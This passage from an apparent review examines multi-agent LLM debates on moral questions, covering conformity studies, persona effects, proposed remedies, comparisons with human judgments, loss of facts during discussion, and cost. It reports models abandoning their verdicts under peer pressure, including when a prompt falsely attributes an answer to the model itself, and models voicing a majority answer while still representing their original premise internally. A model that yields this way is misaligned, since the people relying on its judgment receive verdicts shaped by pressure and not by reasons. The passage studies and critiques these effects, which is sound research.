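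| Model | "Your" answer | The user's | Another AI's | Told to consider it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 76% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 85% |

Wang and Koch emphasise that GPT-4o nearly always adopted an answer that the prompt called its own, while the newer models did so much less often. The last column may matter more for debates, because an instruction to consider a position, with no argument for it, shifted GPT-5.4's answer in 85% of trials. A moderator who asks agents to consider a proposal might therefore change their verdicts just by asking.

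Wang and Koch then argued for the model's real answer to see whether it would keep the planted one. Seven of the models kept it in 26% to 47% of cases, and Qwen-2.5 did in 86%. Wang and Koch interpret this as commitment, like that of people who defend a position because they once took it. But they gave the counterargument in a fresh conversation that repeated the planted line, where the model had not yet defended the planted answer. The result shows that the line sometimes outweighs a counterargument, but not that agents become attached to positions they have argued for.

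The third study is the closest to a moral debate. One agent gave a verdict with reasons, three peers (copies of the same model) argued for positions the researchers had fixed, and the first agent then gave a final verdict. The coalition ratio is the ratio of peers on the agent's side of the scale to peers on the other side. Wang and Koch counted a trial as conformity if the final probability of the agent's original digit was below 50%.

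| Model | 3:0 | 2:1 | 1:2 | 0:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 10.1% | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.4% | 8.7% | 8.6% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 17.0% | 11.4% | 8.8% | 52.2% |
| Phi-4 | 18.2% | 19.7% | 55.8% | 90.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 35.2% | 65.5% | 85.1% | 93.0% |

The first column can show conformity even when all of an agent's peers are supporters, because a supporter could hold a stronger or weaker view on the same side. An agent that moves from 5 to 7 along with its supporters counts as conforming, although it has only become more extreme. The percentages therefore measure how often the agent left its original answer, and they overstate how often it changed sides.

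In all seven models, conformity was lower with one ally than with none. An ally reduced it from 43.2% to 2.9% for GPT-4o, but only from 93.0% to 85.1% for Qwen-2.5. Wang and Koch also found that every model changed its chosen digit less often with an ally. Solomon Asch found the same in the 1950s with human volunteers, who often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer, but did so much less often if one other person dissented.

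Because the group always had three peers, gaining an ally also meant losing an opponent. The pattern across the columns suggests that gaining the ally matters more. If each opponent added the same pressure, conformity would rise about as much from 2:1 to 1:2 as from 1:2 to 0:3. Phi-4 comes close to that, but in the first five models, conformity changes by less than nine points at the first step and rises by 12 to 43 points at the second. It remains unclear why an ally helps, because an ally both keeps the agent from being alone in its position and adds a fresh argument for it.

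Wang and Koch conclude that more capable models are more independent, but their less capable group contains only two models. When all three peers opposed it, GPT-5.4 also changed its original answer more often than the much older GPT-4o did.

A panel with one agent per ethical theory can easily leave one agent disagreeing with all the others, which is the arrangement in which agents yield most. In Maria's case, three agents began with "tell her" and the care ethicist disagreed. If the care ethicist joins them after a round of discussion, its change of verdict is weak evidence that they had the better argument.

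### Sorting changes by their cause

To tell whether peers caused an agent to change its answer, we need to know what it would have answered without them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five copies of GPT-4o multiple-choice questions from a test of academic knowledge. When the copies disagreed, each one answered again under three separate conditions, starting from its first answer each time. It reconsidered alone in the first condition, saw only its peers' answers in the second, and saw their answers and reasoning in the third. The study sorted 5,200 cases this way.

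| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when it reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 37% |
| Held firm alone, but took a peer's answer after seeing bare answers | 960 | 18% |
| Held firm in both conditions, but took a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 3% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32% |

The largest group of changes occurred even without peers, and a study that compared only the first and last answers would have attributed many of them to debate. Hao and colleagues reserve the term "strict conformity" for the second row, which is 29% of the agents that held firm alone. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because an agent that held firm once may still be unstable. On another set of questions, GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt differed in 22% of comparisons, even at temperature 0.

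Changes that required reasoning were no better than changes that followed bare answers, so an argument that changes an agent's answer is not necessarily a good one. Among the 960 cases of strict conformity, where agents changed after seeing only bare answers, 349 corrected a mistake and 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among the 487 changes that required reasoning, 146 were corrections and 166 were new mistakes. The two groups are not fully comparable, since the second contains only agents that had already resisted the bare answers.

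Hao and colleagues then picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and had a single peer support a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer just stated it, 78% when the peer added generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but false explanation. Adding generic text made no real difference to Qwen3-Plus and made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the wrong answer. All three models adopted it most often when the peer gave the false explanation.

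The same procedure could show why Gemini came to agree that nobody was at fault in the Disneyland dispute. Suppose a researcher returns to Gemini's first answer and has it judge again 20 times in each of three conditions. In this invented example, Gemini switches to "nobody" 3 times when it reconsiders alone, 13 times when it sees that two others chose "nobody", and 15 times when it also reads their explanations. The others' verdicts would then account for ten of the switches and their explanations for two more. If the counts were 3, 4 and 15 instead, the explanations would account for most of the additional switches.

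Hao and colleagues could also sort the changes into corrections and mistakes, which nobody can do for the Disneyland dispute. A partial substitute is to replace Claude's explanation with text of the same length that is unrelated to the couple. If Gemini switches just as often, the content of Claude's argument did not matter.

It can be reasonable to follow a verdict given without an argument. A human judge who learns that two careful colleagues disagree with her has some reason to reconsider. That reason is weaker when the colleagues are copies of one model. In Wang and Koch's third study, the peers' agreement was no evidence that they were right, because the researchers had assigned their positions.

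### Giving way without losing the premise

An agent that gives in may still process the question as it did before. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for signs of this inside four open-weight models.

Their questions take two steps. An agent has to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, so it must get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. It first answers "Madrid" alone. Three scripted peers then all state that the answer is Rome, and the agent answers again. Nobody ever writes the word "Spain". If the agent now answers "Rome", the researchers check whether Spain is still active in its internal processing at that moment. (The example only illustrates the method. In three of the four models, the agents that gave in did so on other subjects, such as the countries where people were born.)

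A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and only the last one produces the next word. Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates which words the activity in an earlier layer is pushing the model towards. They checked how often the missing link (Spain, in the example) ranked among the top 100 of the more than 100,000 words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary, then subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity. A score of 0 means no trace of the original premise, and a score near 1 means it was almost always there.

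They also repeated the test with the agent's own first answer hidden from it. The scores below are for agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

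In three of the models, agents that stated the majority's answer still represented the premise of their original answer. Llama did so only when its first answer was hidden. The agents could not simply have been reading the premise back from the transcript, because it remained when their first answer was hidden.

The premise of Spain does not seem to appear automatically whenever a model reads about the Sagrada Familia. In a further test, a coordinator ordered the agents to state a given answer regardless of their own view. The question was the same, but the score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to almost zero in the other three models.

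It is less certain whether the original premise has any influence on the answers of agents that gave in. Ni and Zou artificially strengthened it inside these agents. In Qwen3.5-4B, this brought back the original answer 41% of the time, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated premise. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B and absent in Gemma and Llama. Ni and Zou caution that a represented premise is not a belief. Agents that gave in also represented, to some extent, the premise behind the majority's answer.

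All these tasks were factual, so applying the results to moral verdicts is an inference, though a natural one. A care-ethics agent that switches to "tell her" may still be processing whatever first led it to recommend a week's delay. But the method requires an answer that depends on a single unstated word, and moral verdicts seldom do. For example, "honesty" could be active both in an agent that wants to tell Jo and in one that has considered honesty and decided to wait. Moral and factual answers may also respond differently to pressure. When Wang and Koch repeated their distance study with 17 factual questions, the effect of distance mostly disappeared.

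### Who persuades whom

The agents in the experiments above had no personas. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested whether personas affect which agent gives way in a debate. They drew 500 personas at random from the possible combinations of six traits and assigned them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, all since superseded.

The researchers chose 131 relationship disputes on which human raters were evenly divided. Each persona first judged the disputes alone, on a scale from 1 (the narrator is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are). The researchers then paired personas that disagreed and had them argue in turn for up to five rounds, with a new rating after every turn. A debate ended early if the two ratings became similar.

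Ideology and personality had the strongest effects on the first judgments. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas most. Personas high in openness or agreeableness were more lenient, and highly conscientious ones were harsher. Social class made no significant difference. Every persona group on GPT-4o blamed the narrator on average, as GPT-4o did without a persona, so the overall lean toward blame came from the underlying model.

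In the debates, libertarian personas reached agreement most often, while authoritarian ones argued longer and agreed less. High openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness also went with more agreement. But an agent can reach agreement by persuading its opponent or by giving in, so Liu and colleagues also measured how often an agent's own first verdict was the one agreed on. Personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion did well on this measure, even though low openness and low agreeableness made agreement less likely. It is unclear which ideology was most persuasive, because the paper singles out the libertarian right in one passage and the libertarian left in another.

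These patterns resemble findings about people, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the models express realistic psychology. The models could equally be reproducing stereotypes, since text about authoritarians often describes them as harsh and unbending, and a model told to play one may follow that description.

A smaller test may be the most relevant to panels with stakeholder personas. GPT-4o's average rating was 2.72 when it judged as an outsider, 3.30 when the prompt told it to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82 when the prompt told it to imagine being the narrator's opponent. Casting an agent as Jo's husband would probably push the verdict in his favour as well as bring his concerns into the discussion.

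Liu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that a model assigned to the rating it chose. Confidence rose between the first and last turns in every persona group, whether or not the agent had changed its rating. Another model scored each message for appeals to emotion, authority and logic. All three generally declined, with emotional appeals falling most and logical appeals least.

The decline in logical appeals does not fit well with Liu and colleagues' description of this as a move towards more tempered argument. The agents seem to have argued less while becoming surer, perhaps because each could see its earlier ratings, or because agents close to agreement have little left to argue about. Either way, designers should not treat an agent's confidence at the end of a debate as a measure of how good the arguments were.

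### Remedies

Most tests of remedies for conformity use questions with known answers. For moral questions, the evidence mainly comes from experiments with other aims.

One suggestion is to hide which agent gave each answer. Wang and Koch's second study tested a version of this on 20 moral dilemmas by mentioning an earlier response without saying whose it was. GPT-4o adopted the planted answer in 81% of these trials when the prompt attributed it to GPT-4o itself, 13% when it was attributed to another AI, and 11% when no source was given. Removing the label therefore protected GPT-4o from false claims about its own past answers but made little difference to the influence of other agents. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 8% of answers attributed to another AI but 23% of those with no stated source, presumably because the label had given it a reason to discount them.

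These trials contained only a digit, with no discussion. Anonymity would hide even less in a debate between ethical theories, because a message about duties and universal principles obviously comes from the Kantian.

Having debaters answer privately first has better support on moral questions, since GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict in the synchronous Reddit debates. Some further evidence comes from a study by Liu and colleagues, in which all the personas judged the disputes alone before debating. Reversing the speaking order had no significant effect on their confidence or how often they agreed, but the study did not report whether it affected which verdict won.

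A private answer may help only if the agent can see it later. In Ni and Zou's factual test, hiding the answer raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in from 8% to 89%. Two of the other models also gave in more often, but Llama gave in less often. Showing agents their first answers has a drawback, since an agent that sticks to a poor first verdict is no use in a debate. The record also has to be accurate, because a summary that misreports what an agent said could change the agent's verdict, at least in an older model such as GPT-4o.

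The simplest remedy is to tell agents to think independently. Hao and colleagues gave this instruction to the 20% of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. The instruction worked much better when they used the answer key to select agents that were right and likely to be misled, reducing harmful changes by 13.6 points. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so designers could not select agents this way and would have to accept losing helpful changes along with harmful ones.

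Another approach is to control which agents read one another. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, built a system called DEAR that measures the similarity e between every two agents' conclusions and reasoning after each round. For agent i in a group of V agents, it calculates

tendency to consult agent j = e(i, j) / (V + Σ e(i, k))

uncertainty = V / (V + Σ e(i, k))

where the sum covers all the other agents k. On a panel of four, suppose the care ethicist's message has a similarity of 0.8 to the virtue ethicist's, 0.4 to the Kantian's and 0.3 to the utilitarian's. The sum is 1.5, so the care ethicist's tendency to consult the virtue ethicist is 0.8 / 5.5, or about 0.15, and its uncertainty is 4 / 5.5, or about 0.73. A small trained program uses these numbers to decide whose messages each agent will see in the next round. A second one adjusts how random each agent's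 wording will be.

Wu and colleagues report higher accuracy and lower computing costs than other debate methods on four sets of mathematics problems and four of general questions. None of the sets were moral, and the method would be hard to transfer to moral questions because the programs learn from a reward for correct final answers. If a designer rewarded agreement with human majorities instead, the system might learn to keep agents from reading unpopular views. The method's formula also treats an agent as uncertain when its message differs from the others', so a Kantian agent confident in a position no other agent holds would count as the most uncertain member of the panel.

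Agents' reputations can also distort the decisions of panels that judge one case after another. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) had six scripted peers give GPT-4o wrong answers to reasoning questions. GPT-4o abandoned 24% of the answers it had got right alone, and 38% if the same peers had been correct in earlier rounds. When the peers had been wrong earlier and were now right, it still abandoned 27%, apparently because it had learned to distrust them. The model is old and the questions were not moral ones, but starting every case with an empty transcript takes no extra effort and removes the risk.

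As a further precaution, a designer could run two agents for each ethical theory, so that no agent faces a unanimous group alone. Wang and Koch's coalition results suggest this precaution, though they did not test it as a remedy. With this change, the care ethicist on Maria's panel would have an ally against the six agents that argue for telling Jo. But an ally would help an agent hold out just as much when its theory is mistaken as when it is sound, and one ally may help less against six opponents than against two.

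## Agreement with human judgments, and what discussion loses

Agents' giving way to a majority would matter less if groups reached better verdicts than single models. Researchers have looked for this gain by comparing verdicts with survey votes, labelled moral questions, and Reddit cases on which almost everyone agreed. The agents in these experiments did not represent different ethical theories, so the results are about discussion in general and apply only indirectly to panels like Maria's. Takeshita and colleagues found a gain from combining theories, but their classifiers never exchanged arguments.

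### Five models and a car without brakes

In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions online about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave 1,000 similar dilemmas, with the same instructions, to five models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 4 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek's chat model.

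Each model first voted privately and gave its reasons. If the votes differed, the models read one another's votes and reasons, then took turns arguing, in a new random order each round, until they agreed or had finished five rounds. They agreed from the start on 364 dilemmas and after debate on another 583.

To compare the models with people, Todorov and colleagues used average marginal component effects. Each effect measures how much the chance of being spared changes when one attribute of the characters changes, averaged over everything else that varies between dilemmas. For species, it is

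effect = P(spared, if human) − P(spared, if animal)

Suppose a model faces 100 dilemmas with humans on one side and animals on the other, and saves the humans in 80 of them. The effect is the humans' survival rate minus the animals', or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model with no preference would score 0, and one that always saved the humans would score 1. The published figures imply an effect of about 0.58 for the people in the original experiment, which means they spared the humans in about 79% of such choices.

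There are nine attributes, including age, gender, the number of lives and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The distance from human preferences is the average gap across all nine:

distance = (1/9) × Σ |model's effect − people's effect|

The model in the example would add a gap of only 0.02 for species. These are the overall results:

| Whose decisions | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 alone | 0.111 |
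| Private votes of all five, pooled | 0.209 |
| Grok 4 Fast alone | 0.277 |
| GPT-4.1 mini alone | 0.310 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.313 |
| Group verdicts after debate | 0.315 |
| Llama 3.3 alone | 0.373 |

Pooling the private votes matched human preferences fairly well, because the models erred in different directions. On species, for example, Llama's effect was 0.14 and Grok's was 1. Debate removed this benefit. The group's verdicts were further from human preferences than those of four of the five models alone, even though a debate could take up to 30 messages, compared with one for a private vote. Qwen, whose initial votes were closest to human preferences, changed its vote in 34% of dilemmas, more than any other model.

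Five of the attributes show what happened. The figures for people and for the pooled votes follow from the other published numbers.

| Preference | People | Private votes | Group verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over animals | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Young over old | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | −0.41 | −0.64 |

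On species and numbers, the models' private votes were close to people's preferences, but the group verdicts were far more extreme. Todorov and colleagues conclude that debate reduces nuanced views to simple rules such as "always save humans". On age and gender, where the models disagreed more at first, debate brought them slightly closer to people's preferences.

The last row is odd because, taken literally, it shows that the models preferred to spare people who were crossing illegally and that debate strengthened this preference. That may be true, but a reversed label in the analysis would produce the same result. Reversing the sign would leave the gap between private votes and group verdicts at 0.106 but put the pooled private votes at 0.13, ahead of Qwen at 0.16. It is therefore unclear whether the best single model or the pooled private votes did better.

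A more serious problem is that the comparison changes how votes are counted as well as whether the models discuss the dilemma. The pooled figure averages 5,000 separate votes, whereas the group figure uses one verdict per dilemma, which makes preferences more extreme even without discussion. Suppose that in each of 100 dilemmas, four models vote for the humans and one for the animals. Their pooled votes favour the humans 80% of the time, giving an effect of 0.6, almost the same as people's, but a majority vote favours the humans every time, giving an effect of 1.

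Something like this probably explains much of the result. A model that started in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote as one that started in the majority, after controlling for the model, the topic and the length of its arguments. Most verdicts therefore probably matched what a majority vote would have produced before the debate. This would also explain why the preferences on which the models agreed fastest became the most extreme, because those had lopsided majorities to begin with. Calculating the distance for a majority of the private votes would show how much of the change came from the debate, without a new experiment.

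The distance measure can also rate a group as closer to people when it agrees with fewer of their answers. If 79% of people would save the humans in each such dilemma, a group that always saves the humans agrees with 79% of their answers, while a group that saves the humans in a random 79% of dilemmas agrees with only 67% (0.79² + 0.21²), yet has a distance of zero. The measure suits a system meant to reproduce the spread of public opinion over many decisions, but it can penalise a panel that has to settle one case for siding with most people. Todorov and colleagues decline to call the group decisions morally worse, and they note that the people in the original experiment answered without discussion.

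### Groups that say "unacceptable" more often

Two of the other experiments report that groups gave more correct answers than single agents. *CURIOUSTOGETHER* (Borah, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better when told to be curious and ask one another questions. One of its eight tasks used the harder items from ETHICS, the collection of labelled scenarios that Takeshita and colleagues also used. In a typical item, agents judge whether an excuse is acceptable. For example, having only stolen a candy bar is an acceptable reason to ask a judge for community service instead of jail, but being white is not.

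Each group had three copies of one small open-weight model. They answered separately, discussed the item for two rounds and then gave final answers. Borah and colleagues compared them with a single agent that answered once and with another that kept criticising and revising its own answer until it had used about as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text) as a group. The second comparison makes this a fairer test than the Moral Machine study of whether a group is worth having. These are the percentages of correct answers:

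| Model | One agent, one answer | One agent, similar token use | Group without curiosity prompts | Group with curiosity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 42.3 | 44.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.8 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 45.7 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.7 | 46.7 | 44.5 | 45.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.7 | 46.8 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 47.7 | 47.2 | 59.9 | 64.5 |

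For four of the models, the groups beat the single agent that used a similar number of tokens, by 17 points for OLMo. For Qwen and DeepSeek, the groups did slightly worse. The group columns seem to show each model's better runs, because the averages Borah and colleagues give elsewhere are lower, at about 49% with or without curiosity. The token-matched agents average 45.7%, so the typical gain is probably closer to three points than six.

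The curiosity prompts themselves made almost no difference. Borah and colleagues report a gain of 0.42 points in one table and a loss of the same size in their text, and neither is statistically significant. In some runs, they also told each agent to assume it came from a particular country, which is the closest this experiment comes to giving agents different moral outlooks. These instructions had no clear effect on the ETHICS scores either.

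All the single agents and several of the groups scored below 50% on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance if the labels are evenly divided. Groups running on larger models also scored below 50%, with 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-72B and 46.3% for Llama-3.3-70B.

A scorer that does worse than chance usually has a bias that doesn't suit the test, and Borah and colleagues found one when they read through the answers. Single agents leaned heavily towards "acceptable", especially on questions about duties, while groups mostly leaned towards "unacceptable". The groups were better at catching bad excuses, but they also rejected reasonable ones, such as renting out rooms on Airbnb because the rooms were empty.

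Discussion can raise accuracy just by changing how often the answer is "acceptable", even if the reasoning is no better. Suppose a test has 40 acceptable excuses and 60 unacceptable ones, and neither a single agent nor a group can tell them apart. If the single agent answers "acceptable" 70% of the time regardless of the excuse, and the group 30% of the time, the single agent will be right on 46% of the excuses on average and the group on 54%.

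| | Right on the 40 acceptable excuses | Right on the 60 unacceptable excuses | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28 | 18 | 46% |
| Group | 12 | 42 | 54% |

The group gains eight points on this test but would lose eight if the proportions were reversed. Averaging the accuracy on the two kinds of excuse is one way to correct for this. Both the single agent and the group would then score 50%, because neither can tell good excuses from bad ones. Without such figures for the actual test, it is hard to know whether OLMo's 64.5% reflects better judgment or a bias toward one answer that happened to match the labels.

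Some evidence suggests that something other than the discussion changed the lean. In the Llama-3-8B runs that Borah and colleagues analysed for changes of mind, agents rarely changed their ETHICS answers between the first and last rounds. Voting does not explain Llama's higher group score either. If three copies are each right 48% of the time, independently and on equally hard questions, their majority is right about 47% of the time. The most likely remaining cause is the group prompt, which may have made agents stricter before they read anyone else's answer. Gemini's verdicts on Reddit dilemmas similarly shifted when its prompt described a debate.

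Groups of copies became more tolerant of harm in the experiments on the utilitarian boost, but they also became stricter about excuses. A designer therefore can't correct for a group's lean without first measuring it on the kind of question the panel will face.

### Critics and revisers

The largest reported gain comes from a system whose agents divide up the work instead of defending positions. In *Talk Structurally, Act Hierarchically*, Wang, Moriyama and colleagues (2025) describe TalkHier, which runs on GPT-4o. One agent drafts an answer, and a team of evaluators checks it against different criteria. The evaluators' supervisor summarises their comments, and a reviser rewrites the answer if the main supervisor doesn't accept it. Every instruction to a team member includes the problem's background and the results so far.

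Wang and colleagues tested TalkHier on the 895 moral scenarios in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice examinations. Each question describes two short situations and asks whether the narrator does something clearly wrong in the first, the second, both or neither. The scores were as follows:

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o, majority of seven answers | 65.8% |
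| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning and actions (ReAct) | 69.6% |
| ReAct, majority of seven answers | 75.5% |
| AgentVerse, another multi-agent system | 79.1% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, one model | 82.6% |
| TalkHier | 83.8% |

The gain over a single GPT-4o answer is almost 20 points, or about 175 questions, which is far too large to be due to chance. The lead over o1-preview is only 11 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

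This is still weaker evidence for moral discussion than it appears. The question format multiplies errors, because an answer is right only if both situations are judged correctly. If mistakes on the two situations are independent, 64% on the whole question corresponds to about 80% on each situation, and 84% to about 92%. The situations are also meant to be clear-cut by ordinary standards, unlike Maria's question, which has no answer key. A high score therefore depends more on careful reading than on the ability to weigh one duty against another.

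Wang and colleagues also tested TalkHier with parts removed. The score fell to 73.5% without the evaluation team and to 76.9% without the background information in each message. Removing only the evaluators' supervisor lowered the score by 0.2 points, or two questions, so the criticism helped far more than the hierarchy on this test.

The criticism may have helped because several agents took different roles, or simply because the system did more work before answering. TalkHier used about 48,300 tokens per question, and Wang and colleagues did not let a single GPT-4o agent use as many tokens to check its own answer. The majority vote of seven answers is a poor substitute for that test because they set the temperature to 0, so the answers were probably close to identical and had few independent mistakes to cancel out. The score of o1-preview, a single model that reasons at length before answering,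 suggests that extra work alone can produce most of the improvement, though o1-preview is a different model with different training.

A panel of ethical theories may benefit from an evaluator whose only job is to check whether the answer has misread the case, since that evaluator would have no position to defend and no majority to join. Adding one to Maria's panel would take little work, and it would test whether the panel's remaining errors come from carelessness or from moral disagreement.

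### Facts that drop out

A group of agents can reach the same verdict as most people and still base it on a poor account of the case. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a case remains after agents discuss it. Its moral cases are 710 posts from Scruples, a collection of "Am I the Asshole" posts with readers' votes. Readers disagreed on all the chosen posts, and the agents judged whether each post's author was wrong.

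GPT-5 first divided each post into short factual statements, about 12 on average, and marked those that could change someone's judgment, about eight per post. It then sorted them into four overlapping partial accounts, like those of people who have each heard a different part of the story. Each agent got one partial account and an assigned answer, yes or no. After the opening statements, the agents spent three rounds reading other agents' messages and writing updated views. GPT-5 checked which facts each message still contained.

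Wan and colleagues measured the narrowing of positions with entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

where p is the share of agents giving each answer. With logarithms to base 2, a group split three to three has an entropy of 1, a group split five to one has 0.65, and a unanimous group has 0. Entropy fell steadily over the rounds, and the facts disappeared along with it. The table shows the share of important facts that at least one agent still mentioned after the third round. At the start, it was 100%.

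| Model | Everyone reads everyone | Tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 35% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 77% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 78% | 77% | 78% |

In a chain, each agent reads only its neighbours' messages, and in a tree, messages pass along the branches. GPT-4.1 lost much more than the other two models, perhaps because it writes more briefly. When Wan and colleagues asked the models to summarise news articles, GPT-4.1's summaries averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

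Repeated rewriting alone would lose some facts, so Wan and colleagues also had agents revise their own messages without reading anyone else's. They report this comparison for news stories, the other half of their study. GPT-4.1 lost 19% of the important facts when its agents worked alone and 68% when they discussed the story, so most of the loss came from the exchange.

In one published discussion, a woman and her boyfriend have each paid about $1,000 for a holiday abroad, but his passport has expired. She has reminded him several times, they have argued about it, and she now intends to say nothing more and go alone if he misses the deadline. When the agents reached a consensus at the end of the discussion, their messages contained 40% of the facts. An agent that had lost track of the earlier reminders would probably judge her more harshly, because her silence would then look like a trap.

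The facts that survived were on average more general than those that disappeared. Wan and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate whether the surviving facts, taken together, would seriously mislead a reader about the case. The answer was yes in 31% of the moral cases after one round and 65% after three. These ratings come from a single model, but they are consistent with the loss of detail.

Wan and colleagues also calculate a separate retention score for each agent. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 96% to 18%. This exaggerates the loss because the score is a Jaccard index, which falls when an agent picks up new facts. An agent that keeps all four of its facts and learns four more from its partners scores 4/8, or 50%. The figures for the whole group do not have this problem, because the group starts with every fact.

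The set-up also makes it easy to lose facts. In each round, an agent sees its own previous message and the latest messages from others, but not the original post. If no agent mentions the reminders in one round, none of them can see the reminders in later rounds. A designer can avoid much of this by showing every agent the full case in every round. Agents might still stop mentioning important facts, but they could find them again. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared list of the evidence for the same purpose.

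Telling agents to be stubborn kept their answers more varied but had little effect on how many facts they retained. Mixing models from different companies helped somewhat. On news stories, groups combining GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen retained 60% of the important facts, compared with 36% for groups of three OpenAI models.

### Wrong verdicts on easy cases

Losing facts matters most if it changes the verdict. To test this, Wan and colleagues picked 100 Scruples cases on which readers were almost unanimous and which a single model judged correctly when it saw the whole post. They then had a group discuss each case from partial accounts and took a majority vote. The group's verdict was wrong in 19.2% of cases. (A single run on 100 cases could only give a whole number, so this is presumably an average over several runs.)

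The result shows that a discussion can get an easy case wrong, but not that groups are worse than single models. Wan and colleagues chose 100 cases that the single model had got right, so the group could only tie or lose. If a model and a group were each right on 90% of easy cases and made independent mistakes, the group would still be wrong on 10% of the cases the model got right. Selecting the cases the group got right would instead make the model look worse by the same amount.

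The groups were also at a disadvantage because their agents had partial accounts and assigned answers, while the single model had the full post and could choose its answer freely. A fairer comparison would use all the near-unanimous cases, including those the model had misjudged, and give both sides the full post. It could also let the single model answer as many times as the group had messages, so that the group did not benefit from extra computation. Until someone runs that test, the 19.2% figure is best read as evidence of a risk in discussions where no agent has the full account.

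### How closely groups follow their model

Wan and colleagues also compared the groups' verdicts on the 710 disputed posts with the answers the underlying model gave when asked directly. The two matched in 72% to 76% of cases for GPT-4.1, 68% to 71% for Gemini and 66% to 69% for Qwen, depending on which agents read whose messages. If a group and its model independently gave each answer half the time, they would match in 50% of cases. Wan and colleagues conclude that discussion often pulls a group back towards the answer its model already favoured, even though the agents started with assigned answers and different facts.

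That is plausible, and it fits the evidence that personas change an agent's reasons more readily than its verdict. But the model and the group can also match because they are judging the same post. If its author has plainly behaved badly, both will tend to say so even if neither influences the other. A better test would also compare each group with other models. If GPT-4.1 groups match GPT-4.1's direct answer 74% of the time and Gemini's 73% of the time, the post explains nearly all of the agreement. If they match Gemini's only 58% of the time, most of the agreement beyond chance comes from GPT-4.1's own leanings.

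Wan and colleagues did not test panels of ethical theories. If such a panel nearly always reached the verdict its underlying model gives alone on disputed cases, its members might still produce a useful range of reasons, but their debate would have little effect on the verdict.

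## Cost, and comparison with simple voting or a single model

A debate that ends at the verdict its model would have given alone still costs many times as much as asking the model once. Suppose n agents hold a synchronous debate for r rounds, and each answer is L tokens long. The debate takes n × r calls to a model, and the agents write nrL tokens in total. If every agent rereads the full history, it reads no earlier answers in the first round, nL tokens of them in the second, 2nL in the third, and so on. Added up over all n agents, this comes to

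reread tokens = n²L × r(r − 1)/2

The case description and the persona are extra, because every call repeats them.

Six agents debating for three rounds with 500-token answers make 18 calls, write 9,000 tokens and read 54,000 tokens of earlier answers. ADEPT's debates also had six personas contributing three times each. If the persona file and the case together take up 1,000 tokens, repeating them in every call adds another 18,000. Twelve agents would write twice as much as six but read four times as many tokens of earlier answers. Showing agents only the previous round's answers cuts the 54,000 to 36,000, but makes facts more likely to drop out of the discussion.

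Companies usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. If a written token costs five times as much, the rereading costs as much as writing 10,800 tokens. This more than doubles the bill, even before counting the repeated prompts.

The length of a debate depends on whether the agents answer at the same time or in turn. If each answer takes ten seconds, a three-round debate among six agents takes about 30 seconds when they answer simultaneously and 180 seconds when they answer in turn. Eighteen independent answers could be ready in ten seconds, because they can all be generated at once.

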